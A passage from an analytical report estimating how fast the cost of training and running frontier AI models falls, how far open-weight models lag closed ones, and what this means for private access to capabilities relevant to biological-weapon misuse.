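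Training is harder to estimate because companies rarely say how much computing they used. In an earlier paper, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress in language models from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of about 3 a year. Their estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now get many of their gains from post-training, which includes teaching the pretrained model to reason and follow instructions.

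Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to capture both. Benchmarks quickly become too easy, so no single one can be used to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2025. The researchers instead put models and benchmarks on one numerical scale, much as chess players who have never met can be ranked through shared opponents. They then estimated how much a model's score rises with extra computing, and attributed the remaining improvement to algorithms. They found that better algorithms had the same effect as multiplying computing by about 6 each year. They estimated the relationship between score and computing from only 12 models, all in Meta's Llama family, so the result could be far off.

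A more direct method tracks the smallest amount of computing that has so far been enough to reach a given score. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical fall was 16-fold a year using the median across score levels, and nearly 60-fold using a weighted average. One pair of models fits this faster pace. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training computing, equivalent to a fall of about 40-fold a year.

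These higher figures measure catching up, so they include distillation and everything else that followers learn from the leaders. They are therefore relevant to how capabilities spread, but they are not robust. Results for individual score levels ranged from 2 times a year to about 30,000, sometimes because the first model to reach a score had used far more computing than it needed. Newer models may do well partly because their developers trained them for the tests. Reasoning models also need less computing for training because they use more when they answer, and this method leaves out that extra computing. Ho and colleagues tried a similar calculation, got estimates from 2 to 400 times with a median of about 10, and considered it unreliable.

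### What a few times a year adds up to

The differences between these rates compound quickly. The table starts with a training run that costs $100 million today.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after one year | Cost after three years | Time until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $33 million | $3.7 million | 8.4 years |
| 6 times | $17 million | $460,000 | 5.1 years |
| 10 times | $10 million | $100,000 | 4.0 years |
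| 60 times | $1.7 million | $460 | 2.2 years |

The last row is hard to believe as a forecast. It would bring a recent frontier model down to the price of a cheap phone in three years, and the evidence comes from a short period when developers were rapidly adopting reasoning methods. For planning, it seems sensible to assume that costs fall by a factor of 3 to 10 each year. Even the slow end is fast enough to support the argument, though it would allow twice as long to prepare as the fast end.

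### The access effect and the performance effect

Falling costs help the richest companies as well as everybody else. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a simple model. A developer invests a sum of money, i, which buys a number of computing operations, b. Those operations produce a model with performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

The function f_h describes how much computing a given sum buys, and f_a describes how much performance the algorithms get out of that computing. Combining them gives performance as a function of money alone:

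p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

The "compute investment efficiency" function, f_c(i), gives the performance that an investment of i buys. Chips and algorithms both improve, so f_c(i) rises each year for any i. On a graph of performance against investment, the whole curve moves up and to the left.

As costs fall, more actors can afford a given level of performance, which is the access effect. An actor with a given budget also gets a more capable model, which is the performance effect.

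Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train when it first becomes possible, and that this cost falls 6 times a year. The wait until somebody with a smaller budget can afford it is:

years = log(first cost ÷ budget) ÷ log(yearly fall)

A start-up with $30 million could train such a model after about two years, and a person willing to spend $1 million could do so after a little under four. By then the company that spent the original $1 billion could spend another $1 billion on a model that would once have cost $1 trillion. So a rich developer will probably be the first to find a dangerous capability, and the delay before others reach it gives society some time to build defences.

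Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, which can be measured directly (for example, by how well it predicts text), from its capabilities, which are what it can do in the world. Performance tends to improve smoothly, but a capability can appear suddenly, so nobody can use a cost curve to predict the year in which cheap models will become useful to a terrorist.

In the model, everyone benefits equally from new chips and algorithms. In practice, leading developers keep some methods secret and also increase their budgets. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has about tripled each year. Some of this money goes to running models for customers and testing new ideas rather than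 training. But if a leading developer's training budget grew fourfold a year while efficiency improved sixfold, its effective computing would grow 24-fold a year, compared with sixfold for a rival with a fixed budget.

Some tasks, however, have a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more now barely improves them. Bioweapon advice may also have a ceiling. If an attacker needs only what a competent virologist knows, a cheap model that reaches that level is dangerous even if the leading developers have far better models. Their advantage would matter only if they could use it for defence.

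### Will small developers catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Neil Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that the leaders' advantage will shrink even if they keep outspending everyone else, because additional computing brings diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in computing reduces a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, by less than the one before.

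In a simplified example, the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is the amount of computing, and a leader has ten times as much computing as a follower. If the follower's avoidable loss is 1, the leader's is 0.71, a gap of 0.29. If both then get a thousand times more computing, the follower's avoidable loss drops to 0.35 and the leader's to 0.25, which narrows the gap to 0.10. Even if the leader's advantage also grew from ten times to a hundred, the gap would be 0.18, still smaller than at the start.

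Inferring ability from loss is the weak point in this argument. Two models can have almost the same loss and very different abilities, so a narrowing gap in loss may be poor evidence of who can do what. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, reported the pretraining loss of the company's models as perplexity, a closely related measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and the move to reasoning models.

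Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight reasoning models whose pretraining was equally good. Their scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose about half as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Much of the progress therefore didn't require better pretraining, which is usually very expensive. A small group that can't afford to pretrain a model could download one and apply newer post-training methods to it. The index measures general ability, though, and the group would still need suitable data and skill to improve a model at biology.

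The misuse argument doesn't depend much on this dispute, because small developers eventually reach any fixed level of capability that the leaders have passed, whether or not they catch up with the leaders.

### What would an expert-level model cost?

Predicting when a capability will become affordable requires knowing its starting cost as well as how fast that cost falls, and nobody knows what it would take to train a model that could replace an expert in biological weapons. In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed a way to estimate an upper limit on what it would take to train a similar model, one that can reason about science as well as a person can. They asked how much of a model's writing a judge would need to read to tell it from a human's. If a whole scientific paper isn't enough, the model can presumably do the thinking that goes into one.

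Telling a model's text from a human's is like testing whether a coin is biased. About ten tosses are enough to show the bias of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, but a coin that lands heads 51% of the time may need more than ten thousand. As training makes a model's text more like human text, the judge needs a longer sample to tell them apart. Scaling laws, formulas fitted to past models that relate computing to loss, predict how fast this happens. They imply that training a model to write papers that pass for a scientist's would take about 10^35 operations, around ten billion times as many as GPT-4 took.

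To convert this into dollars, suppose an AI chip in 2023 cost $5,000, performed 10^15 operations a second and ran without a break for three years. These generous assumptions give about 2 × 10^19 operations per dollar. At that price, 10^35 operations would have cost $5 quadrillion, about 50 times the world's yearly output. If better chips and algorithms together cut the cost by two-thirds each year, it would fall to about $85 billion in 2033 and $116 million in 2039. A leading company could perhaps pay for it in the early 2030s, and a well-funded start-up by the end of that decade.

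But this kind of progress can't go on indefinitely. If physical limits allowed only a 250-fold improvement in chips, and algorithms could improve only 10,000-fold, the cost would never drop below $2 billion. Forecasts that such a model will cost a few million dollars by the late 2030s therefore depend on faster progress or a much lower starting point. If the model required 10^32 operations, for example, the minimum cost would be $2 million with the same limits on improvement.

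The true figure is probably lower. The estimate assumes that developers will only train the same sort of model on more text, yet human scientists learn their trade from far fewer papers than any model is trained on. Anthropic's recent disclosures also support a lower figure. In December, Kaplan (2026) published the company's pretraining record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than a billionth of 10^35. These include some models that advanced the frontier.

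The gap of a billion is overstated, because algorithms improved between 2023 and 2026 and each operation achieved more. At 6 times a year, three years of progress would make 10^26 operations worth about 2 × 10^28 at 2023 standards, which is still millions of times short of the estimate. The comparison therefore shows that models become very useful long before they reach 10^35 operations. It doesn't show that they can do everything a scientist can, which is what Barnett and Besiroglu were trying to estimate, nor does it show whether they could guide somebody through making a weapon.

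It also does not show that anybody with enough computing for 10^26 operations could build an equally good model. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the total includes reinforcement learning, a large part of post-training. But it covers only training the models that Anthropic released, and the company also had to pay for the experiments through which it learned how to train them. A reply to the post noted that "most" leaves room for the very strongest models to have used more. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so an outsider relying on published methods would probably need a larger budget.

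At $2 an hour to rent a chip that completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, close to the $100 million run in the earlier table. After three years, the cost would be about $5 million if it fell by a factor of 3 each year, or $140,000 if it fell by a factor of 10.

Rules that apply only above a certain amount of training computation will therefore miss a growing number of capable models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 operations could already miss some of them. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25. If requirements fall sixfold each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 in about 15 months, so even the lower threshold would soon miss such models unless regulators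 kept reducing it.

### Savings that only big developers get

Many algorithmic improvements work best in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture of experts might make a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10^25 operations 4 times as efficient.

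This can distort measurements of progress. In another of his examples, a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the old methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tried the new methods at the 2025 scale, it might find that they were only 2.5 times as efficient. The rest of the apparent gain would have come from training a bigger model.

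Davidson asks whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips. He concludes that the distortion probably matters little for that question, because companies measure their progress every few months. It could matter more for the access effect. As a fixed capability gets cheaper, the training run that produces it gets smaller, and improvements that depend on size start to lose their value. A rate of decline measured on big runs may therefore overstate how fast costs fall for a small group with a small budget. This doesn't affect someone who downloads a finished model, because the model keeps whatever the developer gained from training it at scale.

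### Models that spend longer thinking

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and they usually do better the longer they work. Users therefore pay for part of the performance each time they ask a question, instead of the developer paying for all of it once. Having a model's weights is worth less if the best results also require a lot of computing.

The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *Inference scaling and the log-x chart* (2025) that graphs of models improving with more thinking often show computing on a logarithmic scale, so each step of seemingly steady progress requires spending to multiply. Gundlach and colleagues cite his example of an OpenAI model that achieved a breakthrough on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, at a reported running cost of $3,000. They also found that the total cost of running benchmarks had stayed level or risen, even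 as any given score became much cheaper to achieve, because people kept moving to larger models that reason for longer.

High inference costs delay the danger more than they remove it. If a task cost $3,000 and the price fell 5- to 10-fold each year, it would cost between $30 and $120 two years later. A person planning a mass-casualty attack also doesn't need to run a model for millions of customers. At $10 each, a thousand hard questions would cost $10,000, which many people could find. Inference costs are a more serious obstacle if the attacker needs the model to work alone for months or needs thousands of copies of it.

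Prices could also stop falling for a while. A May 2026 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Competition has made prices fall faster than costs, but a shortage would let sellers raise prices even as the technology improved. It would also raise the cost of renting chips to run a private copy of a model, but not the cost of using a machine someone already owned.

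### Has progress sped up in 2026?

Almost all of these estimates rely on data from before 2026, and there are signs that the pace has changed since. OpenAI has published the loss (prediction error) of 13 models on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these results for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

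A backlog of research and unused computing power at OpenAI may explain the steep part of the curve. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and that solving the problem let it apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power it had been unable to exploit. If so, the curve should flatten again. Mowshowitz mentions other doubts: the sample of code was small, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz still thinks the acceleration is probably real.

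Even if the acceleration is real, costs may not be falling faster, because cheaper methods and bigger budgets can produce the same curve of loss against time. McCandlish's comments are more relevant to costs. He attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to algorithms, and expects progress to speed up further as AI systems do more of the research, even if training runs don't get much larger. If he is right, costs could fall faster than the rates measured in 2024 and 2025 suggest.

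When a company discovers a cheaper way to train AI models, outsiders might not benefit straight away. OpenAI and its rivals now publish far less about their methods than they did in 2017, when Google researchers described the transformer. If the company keeps its discovery secret, it gets a better model right away, but training gets cheaper for everyone else only when they make the same discovery or learn the secret.

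## When can a private person run a model that was recently at the frontier?

To run a frontier-level model, a private person needs a copy of the weights and a machine with enough memory to hold them. A new capability usually appears first in a closed model on a company's servers. Some months later an open-weight model matches it, but is often so large that it needs a cluster of data-centre chips, which people can rent by the hour. Later, developers fit the same ability into a model small enough for one gaming graphics card, and then for an ordinary laptop.

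| Where the model runs | Latest lag behind the closed frontier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chips, owned or rented | 3 to 6 months on public benchmarks, 8 to 10 on private ones | Several measurements from 2026 |
| One gaming card | 6 to 12 months | One estimate, from August 2025 |
| Laptop with 128 GB of memory | Unknown | Scores over time, but no comparison with closed models |
| Ordinary laptop with 16 GB | Unknown | One forecast, which implies about two and a half years |

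Renting has no lag of its own, because customers can hire the chips on the day the weights come out.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, estimated the lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, they took the open-weight model with the highest score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is generous to open-weight models, because it counts one as matching a closed model if there is just a 5% chance that it is better. When they instead required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months. Epoch's earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so open-weight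 models have not been closing the gap.

A newer measurement gives a shorter lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks each model can complete.

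All of these figures count from the date a company releases a closed model. Companies often have stronger models that they haven't released, so the time between a capability first existing and reaching the public is longer than these figures show.

The bigger problem is that public benchmarks make open-weight models look better than they are, especially small ones. Developers can train a model on the benchmark questions, by accident or on purpose, or on thousands of similar problems. A small model can then do well in the tested subjects without having the breadth of a large one. In Epoch AI's data, for example, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, with 14 billion parameters, scored 33% on the GPQA-Diamond science questions in 2024. GPT-4, which Epoch lists at 1.8 trillion parameters, had scored 31%. But Phi-3 Medium's rating was 74 points below GPT-4's on LM Arena, where people ask their own questions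 and vote for the better of two answers. A gap of that size means voters would prefer GPT-4 about 60% of the time.

In 2026, open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind the frontier on a set of eight private benchmarks, whose questions are kept secret, compared with 4 to 6 months on nine public ones. Some of that difference may arise because testers, to protect their questions, often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. But Epoch AI also warns that its own four-month figure may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

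Tests of more specific skills give results in between. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of understanding furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months in hacking. None of these measurements is specific to biology.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open language models, suspects that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American companies do, but he calls it naive to think that this explains their results (*Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, 2026). People who use the models for work have reached a similar view. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, whereas the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of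 the coding tasks that made Anthropic so much money. For difficult real tasks, a lag of six to ten months seems a reasonable working estimate.

### What it takes to hold a model in memory

A model runs quickly only if all its parameters fit in the memory of the chips that run it. The space they need is simple to work out:

memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers have usually stored each parameter as a 16-bit number, so a model with 32 billion parameters would need 64 GB of memory. Quantisation rounds the parameters to fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model needs 16 GB. This usually reduces quality only slightly, by about 1 to 3 points on Artificial Analysis's main index, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026).

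The model also needs working memory for the text it is reading and writing. Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for a text of 8,000 tokens and another 2 GB for software. It also uses a slightly higher figure of 0.54 bytes per parameter, because quantised files keep some parameters at higher precision. A 32-billion-parameter model then needs about 26 GB in total. That fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory that cost under $2,500 in 2025, but not on the older RTX 4090, which has 24 GB.

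Long reasoning takes up more working memory, which leaves less room for the model itself. If the model writes 20,000 tokens before answering, as reasoning models often do, Epoch's allowance for working memory rises to about 16 GB. The largest model an RTX 5090 can hold then falls from about 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion, although there are ways to compress the working memory too.

The biggest open-weight models need far more memory than this. *Kimi K3*, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot's model card. At 4 bits each, they take up 1,400 GB, almost 90 times as much as the 32-billion-parameter model. Moonshot released the model in a 4-bit format, so that figure already includes the usual saving from quantisation.

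Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts. Most of its parameters sit in separate blocks, the experts, and a small part of the model called the router picks which ones to use for each token. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips, says the router picks 16 of 896. The model activates only 104 billion parameters per token, less than 4% of the total, so the chips do only a small fraction of the arithmetic that using every parameter would require. But the router may pick a different 16 for the next token, and nobody can know in advance which ones, so all 896 have to be ready in memory.

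| Model | Total parameters | Active for each token | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 15 GB |
| Qwen3.6 35B A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 19 GB |
| gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 5 billion | 63 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 81 GB (mostly at about 2 bits) |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | About 550 GB at 4 bits |
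| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB |

Activating fewer parameters makes a model much faster on a home computer, because the computer must read every active parameter from memory to produce each token. On a top laptop, a model that used all of its 70 billion parameters produced 8 to 12 tokens a second, while gpt-oss-120B, which activates only some of its parameters, produced 40 to 60.

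A shortage of memory slows a model down but doesn't always make it impossible to run. A computer can keep most of the weights on its drive and load them as needed. Kimi K3's active parameters take up about 52 GB, and a fast solid-state drive reads roughly 7 GB a second, so each token could take about seven seconds. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take about two hours, and one that needed 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than a day and a half. Few people would accept that for everyday work, but someone with only a handful of important questions might.

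### Does a frontier-level model need a hundred chips?

Lambert thinks hardware will keep the strongest models away from most people even if their weights become public. He argued this in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written the week Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that only a few partners could use at first. Anthropic hasn't published the model's size. Lambert guessed 8 trillion parameters and estimated that running it would take around 100 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, at about $10,000 a day, but he warned readers not to treat these numbers as ground truth. He concluded that such a model would give the best attackers better tools, but would not be "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

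His number of chips is reasonable. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 100 of them hold 8,000 GB, which is what 8 trillion parameters need at 8 bits each. At 4 bits, about 50 chips would hold the weights. Older chips with the same memory also rent for much less than the roughly $4 an hour his estimate implies. Spheron, a rental company, lists an 80 GB A100 at $1.55 an hour, so 50 of them would cost about $1,900 a day, though they would run more slowly.

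An attacker also wouldn't need the model all day. Lambert's $10,000 a day is about $420 an hour, so a hundred hours of use spread over several months would cost about $42,000. The same hours on 50 of the older chips would cost under $8,000. Few individuals would spend $42,000 this way, but a small group with modest funds could.

The number of chips needed has also fallen, because smaller models now do the same work. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, and Raschka found that it matched the index score of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released about six months earlier. Fable 5 belongs to the group some writers call Mythos-class models, the kind Lambert had in mind. Ten 80 GB chips can hold Ergo at 4 bits with room to spare. At Spheron's price, they cost about $16 an hour, or $1,550 for a hundred hours. That is a small fraction of Lambert's estimate, and the drop took less than a year. However,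 the index doesn't measure every ability, and Ergo may be well behind Mythos in the skills that worried people.

Prices will probably keep falling. For open-weight models, the price of reaching a fixed score has recently dropped by a factor of nearly 5 each year. At that rate, something that costs $10,000 a day would cost about $2,200 after one year, $470 after two and $100 after three. The original model would still need just as much memory, because the saving comes from new models that do the same work with fewer parameters. It therefore depends on somebody continuing to train and publish such models.

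Hardware is therefore a barrier for roughly the first year after a very large model's release. During that time, people with money and some technical skill could run the model, but not everybody with a laptop could. Setting up one model across dozens of rented chips is a specialist job, though AI models are good at this kind of software task. Customers can avoid the work by using a hosting company that runs the model for them and charges by the token. That company could watch for dangerous requests, whereas one that only rents out chips generally knows who is paying but not what they are asking the model.

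Lambert also mentions that the best closed models come with software that lets them search, run programs and check their own work. A downloaded model doesn't include this software. Not having it would slow down a novice, but others can write similar software and share it as they share weights.

### On one gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best closed models with the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card. It fitted a trend line to each group's scores and measured the time between the lines. The open models lagged by 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's index, 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond and 12.4 months on LM Arena. The longer lag on LM Arena would be expected if small models do best on fixed public questions. Epoch noted that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, and that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

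Epoch had not listed an update by late October 2026, but its index scores from May can be used to make a rough one. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that would fit on a 32 GB card, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, scored 141.6, and its o3, from April 2025, scored 147.3. This suggests a model small enough for one card was 10 to 13 months behind the frontier, though each score could be wrong by several points. If the lag for small models is longer on private benchmarks to the same degree as it is for open-weight models in general, small models would be between one and two years behind on real tasks.

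Rare specialist knowledge may take longer still. Developers train models on thousands of times more text than a 16 GB file can hold, so a model of that size loses most of the detail. It will probably retain a fact that appears in thousands of documents but not one that appears in a single obscure paper. Larger models can store more, and developers can use a mixture of experts to add capacity without much extra computing. A small model might therefore match a large one on general reasoning and still know much less about an unusual pathogen.

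The owner of a small model can partly make up for this by giving it documents to read, either from the web or from a folder of scientific papers, so that it needs to understand the material but not remember it. This works only for written knowledge that the user can find, and a single graphics card has little working memory for long documents. None of the published estimates of how far small models lag behind the frontier measures how well this works in biology.

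### On an ordinary laptop

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. The machine's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB from May 2024 to May 2026, while the top score on Artificial Analysis's index rose from 10 to 47. Doubling a score on this index of test results doesn't mean doubling intelligence, so the article goes too far in saying that intelligence doubled every 10.7 months. It also doesn't compare the laptop models with closed ones, so it doesn't show how many months behind they were. Its most useful finding is that Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and needed only 15 GB for its weights, so nearly all of the progress had also reached machines with far less memory.

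NVIDIA's *Which Windows laptops can hold a large AI model in memory?* (2026) advertises Windows laptops with 128 GB of memory, which previously only Apple's laptops had. Laptops with this much memory are still expensive. A typical laptop has closer to 16 GB, and the operating system and other programs need some of that.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model for devices with 16 GB of memory. By October it was running on a phone (Willison, 2025, *Video of GPT-OSS 20B running on a phone*). OpenAI described its results as similar to those of o3-mini, a closed model released six months before it. But in Epoch's data, gpt-oss-20b scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, well below o3-mini's 77% and level with o1-mini, which was released 11 months before gpt-oss-20b. No one has repeated this comparison systematically for ordinary laptops.

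Pateder, in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, predicts that a model matching Claude Fable 5's benchmark scores will run on a device with 16 GB of memory by early 2029, about two and a half years after Fable 5's release. Pateder extended past trends in open-weight models of different sizes and assumed no improvement in laptops, so the forecast is conservative in that respect. Pateder expects equal performance on real tasks to take another 6 to 12 months, which would put it between mid-2029 and early 2030.

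This is one person's extrapolation from 2026, but developers have shrunk models faster than it requires. A 16 GB device can hold a model of roughly 20 billion parameters. Ergo used 1.1 trillion to match Fable 5, so developers would have to shrink such a model about 55-fold in a little over two years, or about sixfold each year. By Epoch's figures, Google's Gemma 2 27B slightly overtook a year-old version of GPT-4 on LM Arena in June 2024 with a 67th of the parameters. But GPT-4 was an early and probably inefficient design, so today's models may be harder to shrink.

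Another forecast, in *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), is that a single RTX 5090 gaming card will run a model as good as GLM 5.2 within roughly 18 months. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, was already some months behind the closed frontier when it came out in June 2026, so the total lag would be nearly two years. That is longer than the 6 to 12 months that Epoch measured in 2025.

Such trend lines can fail quickly. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* fitted a line to the shrinking gap on one benchmark and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. It added that a single benchmark might not reflect the overall gap. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

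### How weights reach the public

All of these lags apply only if somebody keeps publishing weights. Publication is one of the three ways a model can leave a company's control, along with theft and retraining by another organisation.

Nearly every model in this section is available to private users because a company published its weights. Companies do this when they see some benefit in it. They may hope to undercut a rival, attract customers or gain a reputation for keeping up with the leaders, but these reasons can disappear. In spring 2026 Meta, once the best-known American publisher of open weights, offered its new Muse Spark model only through its own service. Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus, although it continued to publish smaller models such as Qwen3.6 27B. Keeping only the largest models closed would do little to keep capabilities off private hardware, because the smaller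 models are the ones people can run at home.

Companies that stop releasing open weights can also resume. Mozilla reported in September that a major American developer had returned to open weights, and by October Meta had an open version of Muse Spark. One company's decision to stop delays the next open release only until a competitor catches up.

Licences are a weak barrier because a person planning mass murder has no reason to obey them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the conditions that developers now attach to their weights, such as rules on acceptable use or a separate agreement for hosting companies that earn more than $20 million. Most of these conditions have never come before a court, though they may influence large businesses.

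A law against publishing model weights would be stronger. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Lambert argues that a national ban would only move the best open-weight models to another country, and that governments should instead monitor specific dangerous abilities.

A model's weights can become public through theft even if the developer never decides to release them. In 2023, for example, someone posted Meta's LLaMA weights online. Better security and larger files can make theft harder. Copying 1,400 GB over a connection of one gigabit a second takes about three hours, which gives a company time to notice if it monitors or limits the data leaving its servers. A thief might also not share the weights. A foreign intelligence agency, for instance, would have good reasons to keep a stolen frontier model secret.

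Retraining is the hardest route to close, because nobody has to take anything. One method is distillation, which companies can fight by blocking accounts that collect large numbers of their models' answers. But Lambert thinks people focus too much on distillation. Much of today's training takes place in "environments", sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring. The leading American companies pay outside suppliers very large sums for new environments, and followers buy them later for much less. Lambert expects followers to have more trouble in specialised fields such as healthcare and law, where the data are more private than computer code. If biology is similar, followers could lag further behind in it than they do in general.

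### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government could do more than any other to slow publication, because Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (the maker of the GLM models) are all Chinese. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover running a model overseas if it contains restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of a model over the internet.

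China's draft rules would ban the export of some technologies and require permission for others. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

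The draft would treat open-weight models more leniently, exempting technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers and simplifying licensing for new open-source exports. It has not stopped publication so far. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most capable open-weight model yet, 19 days after the draft appeared.

The licensing rule would still let officials refuse a release. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three possible outcomes for the first Chinese model at the level of Mythos: its developer publishes it like any other model, releases it first to companies and later, in a limited form, to consumers, or keeps it secret within laboratories and ministries. A model that could help terrorists would threaten China too, so the government has its own reasons to block its release.

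Even if Chinese developers stopped publishing model weights entirely, this might not gain much time. By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model was 84 days further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one, so the lag would have grown by about three months. The delay could grow over time, because American developers would no longer have Chinese models to learn from or compete with. To keep a capability off private hardware for many years, governments would have to stop every developer able to reach it from publishing models that have it, and the number of such developers rises as training gets cheaper.

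## Does access to AI enable untrained people to make biological weapons?

A model on a private computer makes mass-casualty attacks more likely only if it helps someone do what they could not have done otherwise. Researchers call this help "uplift", which is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with only the internet and other existing tools. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI models from mid-2025 were no more likely to finish the main tasks than novices without them. But the same generation of models helped novices a great deal with written problems, and models have improved since. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models, so how much uplift they give novices in the laboratory is unknown.

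### Why the argument is mostly about biology

An AI model supplies knowledge but not materials or equipment, so it helps far less with building a nuclear bomb than with building a biological weapon. Ordinary research laboratories already have much of the equipment for biology, so lack of knowledge is a larger part of the difficulty.

A contagious disease can also infect far more people than the attacker could afford to infect directly. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection. Real outbreaks slow as people become immune or avoid each other, but bombs and chemical weapons don't multiply at all. Anthropic says it made biological weapons a major early focus of its safety tests because of the potential consequences.

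### What models know

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, such as why an experiment might have failed. Each question lists several statements, and the person or model must select all the true ones and no false ones, so guessing rarely works. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model did better in early 2025 than 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities.

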